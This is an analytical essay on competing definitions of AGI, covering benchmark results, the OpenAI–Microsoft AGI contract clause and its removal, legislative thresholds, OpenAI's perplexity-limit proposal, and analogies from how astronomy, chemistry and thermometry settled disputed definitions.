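Results on games and proofs reveal little about whether a system meets OpenAI's own definition, which depends on paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a more direct test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for the original Astra.

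The model that Brockman and Huang discussed matched professionals on roughly one project in five. Fable 5.2 matched them on close to half, but the Charter requires a system to outperform people, not just to match them. Freelance projects are also a small part of the economy, and they exclude looking after patients, managing staff and many other jobs that people do in person or over several years.

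DeepMind's levels are harder to apply. Today's models are much stronger than those the original paper called "emerging", but without an agreed list of tasks, nobody can show that any of them has reached a higher level.

| Definition | What it requires | Newest evidence | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Broad and strong ability, by the standard people apply to one another | Conversation and expert-level problem solving by February 2026; stronger models since | Met |
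| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy, and better performance than humans at most economically valuable work | Fable 5.2 at 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index; no measurement of the whole economy | Not met on the closest measure |
| ARC Prize | Ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently | GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3; no measurement of "any skill" | Not established |
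| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten mental abilities | GPT-5 at 57% in 2025; no score for later models on the project's website in August 2026 | No current measurement |
| DeepMind's "competent AGI" | At least the level of the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks | No agreed list of tasks | No measurement |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Strong results in games and formal proofs; no ruling by the judges | Not established |

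People using these definitions could accept every figure in the table and still reach different verdicts. To that extent their dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense. Huxiu is therefore wrong to treat the disagreement itself as proof that AGI has not arrived. It assumes the arguments would stop if a system had really crossed the threshold, but people with different thresholds would go on arguing however capable the system became.

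Some of the disagreement is about facts, however, especially how reliable the systems are. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. An enthusiast can quote the first figure and a sceptic the second for the same model. They may still disagree about whether reliability will improve quickly, which further measurements can answer. Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI on its own, which lost $62,000 in four months after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. One shop proves little about what other systems could do, but its losses count as a failure under any definition that requires a machine to run a business.

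### People who put the date earlier or later

Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, years before Astra. He told Musser that language may be an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains much wider abilities. The range of things that language models can now do supports this claim about machines. Human brains work differently, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas sets no minimum level of performance, so today's low scores on office work do not count against his view.

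Joscha Bach thinks AGI is still in the future because he requires a system that learns far more from far less reading. More success at work would not satisfy him if it took another huge increase in training data. Goertzel also thinks that AGI has yet to arrive. He told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. That alone would not disqualify Astra, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would meet most definitions. His more serious objection is that it lacks a creative spark. This autumn's proofs cannot confirm or refute that until someone specifies what work would count as creative.

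Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can. On 25 November he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 had already been released, so he evidently did not think either had clearly met even this modest standard. He differs less than it seems from the academics in Nature, who accept a system with some surprising gaps, whereas he wants the typical human abilities to be there.

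A stricter definition gives a much later date. In a survey that ended in May 2026, experts and skilled forecasters gave a median date of 2050 for a system that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). They answered before Astra and might choose an earlier year now. But most of the gap between them and Legg probably comes from the definition, because very few people are among the top 10% of experts in even one field.

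### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit its conclusion. Musser writes that whenever a machine mastered chess, Go or conversation, researchers redrew the line between machine and human to keep the two apart. He says the leading AI companies are now trying to remove that line.

Forrester's charge that Marcus raised the threshold is only partly fair. The bet's prize-winning books and discoveries do go well beyond ordinary human ability. But Marcus and Brundage published the list 20 months before Astra, so it was not a response to the model. They based it on Marcus's proposals from 2023 and 2024 and left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which made the test easier for software. The list has hardly changed, so a better criticism is that Marcus set the threshold too high from the start, and that he now stresses the bet more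 than the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

ARC Prize has also replaced its test twice as models improved, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own successors. It said from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, so it was consistent in refusing to call Astra AGI. Replacing a test is reasonable when a high score doesn't show the ability people cared about, as happened with chess. But the next version could demand too much. Most people have never made a major innovation or built a better version of themselves, so a test that required either would not measure the gap between machines and ordinary humans.

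Standards for AGI can also be lowered. Huang used three different standards (exams, popular agents and one new model) and never explained why he changed them. Forrester set its criteria in advance, but they were low from the start. It requires "competent AGI" to build tools, learn and collaborate, but says such a system works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system limited to one domain is not general in any usual sense, and one that needs close supervision could not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Forrester found that Astra only just met the learning criterion, because what it learned disappeared at the end of each run.

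Brockman's case is less clear, since he never claimed that Astra met the Charter. But the Charter had been OpenAI's public standard since 2018, and he offered nothing specific in its place. Huxiu notes that one OpenAI executive expected AGI by the end of the year, another said the company was 80% of the way there, and a third said the concept had become spiritual.

The problem is likely to return next year. On 8 October the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026*. The last of its nine predictions for the next twelve months is "AGI 2027". Lee notes that the report grades its own predictions each year and promises to judge them by all their conditions, not just the easiest. Of the previous year's ten, it marked two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. But the AGI prediction has no conditions, so Benaich will have to choose them after he has seen the results.

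## Who has set definitions of AGI so far

Benaich can leave his AGI prediction vague because nobody's income depends on the result. But from 2019 to 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied valuable rights to the arrival of AGI, so the companies had to agree on what the term meant and who could say it applied. They changed the arrangement several times before dropping it. Legislatures, standards bodies and forecasting platforms have also written definitions, though lawmakers who impose duties on developers have mostly avoided the term.

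### The clause of 2019

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore sell what OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. The clause would leave the most powerful technology under the control of the non-profit that governed OpenAI.

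The contract's definition stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. It describes AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The Charter's wording is almost the same but uses the plural "systems", a difference that could matter in a legal dispute. If one OpenAI system outperformed accountants and another outperformed programmers, the company might eventually meet the Charter's definition without having the single system that the contract describes.

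OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, according to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which began his first case against OpenAI. OpenAI could thus end some of Microsoft's rights under their contract by declaring that it had attained AGI. Microsoft may have accepted this because AGI seemed remote. In a 2018 internal email quoted by GeekWire, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough in AGI when he visited OpenAI the year before.

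In a complaint filed in February 2024, Musk alleged that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and he asked the court to confirm it. As evidence he cited GPT-4's exam results, such as a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, and a statement by Microsoft researchers that the model could be seen as an early but incomplete version of AGI. None of this shows that GPT-4 outperformed people at most paid work, or that it was highly autonomous. The complaint describes AGI more loosely, as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which GPT-4 came closer to meeting. Musk also had an interest in the verdict, since he had founded a rival AI company in 2023.

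Musk's stronger point was about who decided whether AGI had arrived. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Musk alleged that the new members had too little expertise to judge the question independently. According to California Insider, one of his lawyers later said that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had confirmed in court that he personally vetted and approved them. If so, Microsoft, which would lose from a declaration of AGI, had a say in who could make that declaration.

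### A profit figure and an unpublished paper

OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in 2023. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, and that Willison quotes, they would consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion.

This condition made sense as protection for investors, who would lose nothing until OpenAI's technology could repay them, but it is a strange description of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion by putting advertisements in a chatbot no more capable than last year's, while a brilliant system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. The figure is also less exact than it looks, because the condition concerned the *ability* to make profits, which someone would have to forecast, rather than profits already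 made.

In June 2025 the magazine Wired reported that this profit test was an addition to the older clause. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself under the Charter's definition, but it needed Microsoft's agreement to declare "sufficient AGI", meaning AGI that could generate the profits.

Wired also reported that an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", had complicated OpenAI's talks with Microsoft about a new contract. The paper placed systems on a scale without fixing one point on it as AGI. If it had put OpenAI's current models near the bottom, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI told Wired that the paper was an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research. A contract can thus discourage a company from publishing a careful definition that could later limit its claims.

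### An independent panel

Under new terms that Microsoft (2025) announced in October, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. Once the panel did so, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would no longer lose access to OpenAI's technology at that point, and could use its models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

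The panel was an improvement, since OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of its own claim. But the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts, what definition they would apply, what evidence they would see or whether either company could appeal. *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* (2026), from the newsletter Sources, called the arrangement "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit". Independent experts would still have had to decide how much work is "most", how to value unpaid work and how much human checking a "highly autonomous" system may need.

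In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The definition was still private.

### Dates instead of a definition

Two months later the companies replaced the test with fixed dates. The terms Microsoft (2026) published in April do not mention AGI, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

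| What Microsoft receives | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights to the technology | Until AGI | None |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

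Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* (2026) also reports this. A small doubt remains because, as Aguilera Briones notes, the published terms do not show whether the panel still has any function. Brockman said in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which suggests that the panel has none.

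Microsoft gave certainty and predictability as its reasons for the new deal. An example with invented figures shows why these might matter to both companies. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. With fixed dates, both companies know the total will be $50 billion. Under the October terms, if the panel verified AGI at the start of 2028, OpenAI would have paid only $20 billion. The panel's reading of the definition would then make a $30 billion difference, enough to justify years of litigation. Both companies would have to guess the panel's decision to plan their spending, and lenders and shareholders would face the same uncertainty.

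A vague condition can still appeal to both parties when the event seems far off and they disagree about how likely it is. In 2019, if OpenAI thought AGI was near and Microsoft thought it was distant, each could believe it had the better deal. That appeal fades as the event approaches, because each side can then imagine losing an actual dispute.

According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, the companies renegotiated because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared that this would break their contract. Siegler describes a trade in which OpenAI gave up the AGI clause, which had put it in "a position of power over Microsoft", in exchange for the freedom to sell through Amazon. Sources concludes that access to more computing power was worth more to OpenAI than the clause. The companies never publicly explained why they removed AGI from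 the terms, so these accounts of their motives are plausible inferences.

The date protected both companies' income but did not serve the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of purely commercial hands. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. Some protection may remain. Altman testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could commercialise the technology only to the extent that OpenAI did, so if OpenAI withheld some research for safety reasons, Microsoft would not get it either. That rule depends on what OpenAI sells, which is much easier to establish than whether a system is AGI.

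### A trial without a ruling on AGI

Musk withdrew his first complaint in June 2024 and sued in federal court two months later. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This is much looser than OpenAI's own definition, which is the best known. It leaves out autonomy, paid work and the word "most", so a chess computer might qualify. The sentence only introduced the company's mission, and OpenAI's lawyers probably did not intend it as a definition.

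In the case that reached trial in spring 2026, Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. AGI was central to the mission he accused them of betraying, but The Information reported that the lawyers hardly discussed what AGI was. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

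On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided what AGI is or whether GPT-4 was an example of it. It might not have decided either question even if Musk had sued in time, because his claims at trial did not depend on the answer. Musk said he would appeal.

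### What legislatures have written

In December 2017, Senator Maria Cantwell and others introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, an early attempt to put AGI into American law. It defined AGI as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" that seems at least as intelligent as a person across a range of "cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". Taken literally, the words "notional" and "future" exclude any machine that exists. Congress did not pass the bill, and the flaw would have done little harm if it had, because the bill mainly set up an advisory committee.

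In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI systems to government testing. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Many researchers would call a system with the first two abilities AGI, and would expect a superintelligence to far exceed human abilities.

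Lawmakers who have imposed duties on developers have usually relied on quantities that are easier to measure. The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI" models rather than AGI. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition does not mention people, so lawyers need not argue over whether to compare the model with a median adult or an expert. In 2025 guidance, the European Commission said that a model will normally count if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would be too narrow, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

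The Act puts stricter duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models for serious dangers and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it reads in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold, while one with 120 billion parameters that reads the same number of tokens needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above it.

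A developer can estimate how much computation training will use before it begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. But computation is only an indirect measure of those abilities. If a better training method halves the computation that a given ability requires, an equally dangerous model can fall below the threshold. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and lets the developer of a model above it argue that the model does not. The Act ultimately compares a model's abilities with those of the most advanced AI models, rather than with those of humans.

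California made a similar choice in 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Neither law needs to settle whether AGI exists, because a legislature that wants safety reports from the largest developers can identify them by size. But a count of calculations would be of little use to a legislature that wants to help workers replaced by AI.

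### An international standard and a forecasting question

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defined AGI in their 2022 vocabulary of AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989. They use "AGI" and "general AI" as synonyms for a system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". They add in a note that people often use "AGI" in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can.

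The main definition is so undemanding that ChatGPT arguably met it on the day of its release. The word "satisfactory" is unclear unless someone specifies who must be satisfied, since a customer who wants a holiday itinerary has lower standards than a hospital. National standards bodies vote on such documents and review them regularly, which gives the definition more public legitimacy than the one in the Microsoft contract. But the standard's definition was of little use for deciding anything, which may have made it easier to agree on. A vocabulary is meant to help engineers understand one another, and the note about the two senses probably does that better than the definition.

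Forecasters need something much stricter, because a question about the future is worthless if nobody can tell when it has been answered. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a long-running question asks when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. A single system must do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send text, images and audio;
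- control a robot that assembles a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions;
- average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These rules specify much of what a phrase like "better than humans at most cognitive tasks" leaves open. But because they are so specific, a system that could do every office job in the world would fail if it could not build the car. In 2024 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues also found errors in 57% of the virology exam questions they checked, including wrong answers in the official key. A system that knew virology perfectly might therefore score below 75% and fail.

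An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a system to score well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training. The limit was a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but developers now train models on huge amounts of internet text and rarely disclose exactly what is in it, so outsiders can hardly check the condition. Metaculus cannot simply change the rules, because people have already made predictions under them. A forecast from the site is therefore about when AI will pass a particular set of tests, and headlines that call it a date for AGI leave out most of what the forecasters were asked.

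### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold that uses neither the term "AGI" nor a list of tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later Altman and Brockman built on his idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

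A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers run the model on text it has not seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the model's log-perplexity, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be.

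Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models, such as a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two principles from the later post: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

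Perplexity is useful because it is a continuous measure and a developer cannot improve it by practising one kind of puzzle. But it does not compare a model with people, which the principle about limits requires. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By that comparison, models surpassed people years ago, so somebody would still have to establish which perplexity corresponds to which level of ability relative to humans.

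Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a 100-word passage into 120 tokens and scores 0.70 per token, while another splits it into 168 tokens and scores 0.50 per token. Both total 84, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks far closer to any fixed limit per token. Dividing the totals by the number of words would give both models 0.84, so a better formula would answer this objection without abandoning the proposal.

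It is less clear who could check the scores. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its own models on code from its private codebase. Outsiders cannot repeat the test without the code, and if OpenAI published the code, developers could train on it. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and run every company's models on it, though the companies would have to give that body access to unreleased models.

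Such a body would need to start soon. Cotra and Denain calculate that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would take about seven weeks to pass through Pachocki's window at the new rate, down from about eleven months at the earlier one.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post gives no first limit, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty. Downes considers the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first proposal, especially as Pachocki suggests a condition for going further. But nothing prevents any of the companies from continuing until they agree on a numerical limit and on someone to enforce it.

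### Scoring definitions and auditing their authors

A definition can be precise and still leave too much power with its author. Aguilera Briones therefore examines the two separately, in a framework published in June 2026. One part scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, for the specific purpose of settling public claims about AGI:

1. Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
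2. Does it require breadth across tasks that nobody can choose after seeing the results, or success on unfamiliar ones?
3. Does it make clear whether the system must act autonomously?
4. Does it specify the comparison group or other standard precisely enough to test?
5. Does it keep the same meaning over time, with any changes recorded and applied only to later results?

Aguilera Briones gives these scores:

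| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals or beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

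No definition scores high on everything. Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support this claim only under the definition in the top row, and only if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. AI systems have since scored higher, but this does not change the definitions' scores, which do not depend on how capable machines are.

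Aguilera Briones admits to having chosen the definitions, written the criteria and done all the scoring alone. Nobody has yet tested whether other people would give the same marks, and they might not. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gets "high" for testing, but two testers can use different questions under their scheme and reach different totals, so a second scorer could defend "partial". The definition in the top row is Aguilera Briones's own composite of views others have expressed, which makes its poor marks less informative. The criteria are useful as a list of faults to look for, but the marks should not count as measurements.

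The other part is an audit of the people and institutions behind a definition. It has five questions, and Aguilera Briones does not score the answers. The table applies the questions to two versions of the Microsoft contract and to the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Question | Contract of 2019 | Contract of October 2025 | EU threshold of 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | The European Parliament and the member states' governments |
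| Who gains? | OpenAI from a yes, Microsoft from a no | The same, but with less at stake | Developers below the line, and countries that want to protect them |
| Who certifies? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Developers report their models, and the Commission can designate others |
| Who checks? | Nobody, short of a lawsuit | The expert panel | Independent scientific advisers and the EU's courts |
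| Who may revise it? | The two companies | The two companies | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object |

The EU threshold is more accountable than the contract's definition in every respect. The public can read the rule, a developer can challenge it in court, and elected politicians can block a change. None of this was true of the contract, whose definition outsiders could not read until it no longer mattered. But the governments that negotiated the EU rule were not disinterested. In 2023, France and Germany, which both had promising AI companies, resisted strict rules for the most general models.

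The threshold would be a poor definition of AGI, however, because it measures no ability. Aguilera Briones argues that good governance and a good test are separate achievements. Hendrycks and colleagues offer nearly the reverse, with a detailed test but no outside body to certify the results or hear an appeal.

Aguilera Briones is most concerned about countries that use definitions written elsewhere. The nineteen countries in a Latin American index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of AI investment. They have little influence over the tests and thresholds that companies and richer governments adopt. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it became inconvenient, but a country that had copied their definition into its laws would have had no part in those talks.

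Aguilera Briones wants countries to share a definition rather than each write their own, because a shared one lets governments compare results and saves small states the expense of developing tests. But each country needs enough experts to understand a foreign definition, object to it and refuse later changes. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that this advice would benefit researchers in the same field. Employing a few people who can read a benchmark critically is cheap by the standards of AI policy, and costs far less than building a data centre.

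## How other sciences settle disputed definitions, and how AI differs

Scientists have often had to share a definition that some of them disliked. Astronomers had to agree on what a planet is, chemists and physicists on what counts as discovering an element, and economists on when a recession began. Geologists had to decide whether to add an epoch to Earth's history. Physicists took more than a century to turn temperature into a quantity that two laboratories could compare. Several of these decisions have lasted despite loud protests, and the reasons they lasted help show what a lasting definition of AGI would need.

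### Eight planets, by a show of hands

Astronomers long managed without a definition of "planet". Then in 2005 Mike Brown of the California Institute of Technology announced a body beyond Neptune that appeared to be larger than Pluto, which made it hard to call only one of them a planet. The new body, now called Eris, needed a name, but the International Astronomical Union (IAU) used different procedures to name planets and smaller bodies. Ekers (2006), then the union's president, pointed out in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that the IAU had been the arbiter of planetary names since 1919, although no law could enforce its decisions.

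A committee first proposed to count almost every round body that orbits a star and is not a moon. This would have given the solar system twelve planets at once, with more to follow. Many astronomers at the union's meeting in Prague objected, and on 24 August 2006 they voted on a different text. Under the resolution published by the IAU (2006), a planet is a body that:

1. orbits the Sun;
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round;
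3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition. The astronomers voted by holding up yellow cards, and so many supported the definition that nobody counted the cards. A separate resolution, which made Pluto the model for a new class of objects, passed by 237 votes to 157. A proposal to call them "plutonian objects" failed by 183 to 186.

The union had almost 10,000 members, but only those in the room could vote, according to The Space Review. Space.com's *Pluto Demoted* put their number at 424, about 4% of the membership. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, told Space.com that the definition "stinks, for technical reasons" and that he expected astronomers to overturn it.

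The resolution fails to say how clear a neighbourhood has to be. Earth shares its part of the solar system with thousands of asteroids. But the astronomer Steven Soter calculated in 2006 that each of the eight planets has thousands of times the mass of everything else in its orbital zone, while Pluto has less than a tenth of the mass of its neighbours. The gap is so wide that any reasonable cut-off gives the same eight planets. Nobody has found a similar gap for AI, so a vague threshold for AGI leaves real systems in dispute.

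Textbooks still list eight planets, and astronomers have not overturned the definition, although some planetary scientists ignore it. In 2018 Philip Metzger, Stern and colleagues reported that in two centuries of research they had found only one paper, from 1802, that classified planets by whether they had cleared their orbits. Scientists who study Pluto's mountains and glaciers often call it a planet, because their work depends on its shape and not on its neighbours. New Mexico's House of Representatives also declared Pluto a planet in 2007, and Arizona made it the official state planet in 2024.

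### Certifying a new element

The heaviest elements are not known to occur in nature, so physicists make them by firing one kind of atom at another. During the Cold War, laboratories in Berkeley, Dubna and later Darmstadt made competing claims to have discovered elements beyond number 100. The international unions of chemistry and physics (IUPAC and IUPAP) set up a group to resolve them. According to *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2020), the group published its criteria in 1991 and its verdicts a year later, but the three laboratories disputed them. The unions and laboratories agreed on names for elements 101 to 109 only in 1997, after IUPAC had dropped a rule against naming elements after living people.

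Under the 1991 criteria, discovering an element means showing by experiment, "beyond reasonable doubt", that a nucleus exists with a number of protons nobody has identified before. The nucleus must last at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, roughly the time it needs to acquire its outer electrons. The group chose this limit because electrons give an element its chemical properties, and the group doubted that the word "element" made sense without them. So even this definition depends partly on what chemists care about.

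The unions have since set out a procedure for judging claims:

1. The laboratory publishes its data, normally in a peer-reviewed journal, and states plainly that it is claiming a discovery.
2. The two unions appoint six experts from different countries, none of them from an institution that has made or disputed the claim.
3. The experts weigh the evidence against the criteria, and may ask for the raw data.
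4. Between two and four referees review the experts' report.
5. Anyone may comment for five months before the unions decide whether to make the report final.

Hofmann and colleagues do not accept a paper that reports only a "possible indication" of a new element as a claim to have discovered one. By that standard, Brockman's remark that people might later date AGI to about September 2026 would not even count as a claim that AGI had been achieved.

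The experts judge how strong each measurement is, rather than simply counting the criteria a claim meets. The 1991 group wanted a second laboratory to repeat every discovery, preferably by a different technique. Because detecting even one atom can take immense labour, it made an exception for data that left no reasonable doubt. Experience has supported this compromise. According to Hofmann and colleagues, other experiments have reproduced every result that the experts accepted. Nobody could repeat the experiment behind Berkeley's 1999 claim to element 118, and Berkeley withdrew the claim before the unions had recognised it. The laboratories accepted the later verdicts on elements 110 to 118.

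### Temperature without a starting point

In the eighteenth century, a committee could not have settled the meaning of temperature by a vote, because nobody had a thermometer good enough to apply the result. Makers calibrated their thermometers against things they hoped would always be at the same temperature. Lecture notes from NYU list two of the proposals: the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still.

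Boiling water seemed a better choice, but the best thermometers of the time disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where it boiled. The Royal Society in London appointed a committee in 1776 to deal with the problem, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026), which draws on a 2004 book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Air pressure was part of the cause, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. Dissolved air also affected the result. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc had already spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually got a stable fixed point by measuring the steam above the water instead. Chang writes that fixed points that do not occur naturally "must be manufactured".

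Two fixed points did not make a scale. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduces Chang's figures for three thermometers that agree at freezing and boiling but not in between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

A physicist who wanted to find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter would need a thermometer that already gave the true temperature. In the nineteenth century, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress without one by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how he built them. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. The results counted against mercury thermometers,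 because a type of instrument that gives different readings for the same temperature can't be right, but they did not prove that air thermometers were right.

Physicists then used these imperfect instruments to build better theories, and the theories to build better instruments, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based an absolute temperature scale on the theory of heat engines and revised it when James Joule's work changed the theory. Scientists needed a way to measure temperature before they could say what it was, but they also needed some idea of what it was to know what counted as measuring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this circularity is not vicious because scientists improved the two answers together.

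Researchers therefore don't need a perfect definition of general intelligence before they start measuring it. They can begin with rough tests, then correct both the tests and the concept. They have already done this in response to the uneven scores of recent systems.

But iteration requires instruments that agree, and AI researchers could check, as Regnault did, whether their own do. Suppose two teams independently write sets of questions to test Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, and give both sets to the same three systems.

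| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team's test | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| Second team's test, if the two are comparable | 55 | 61 | 68 |
| Second team's test, if they are not | 70 | 58 | 61 |

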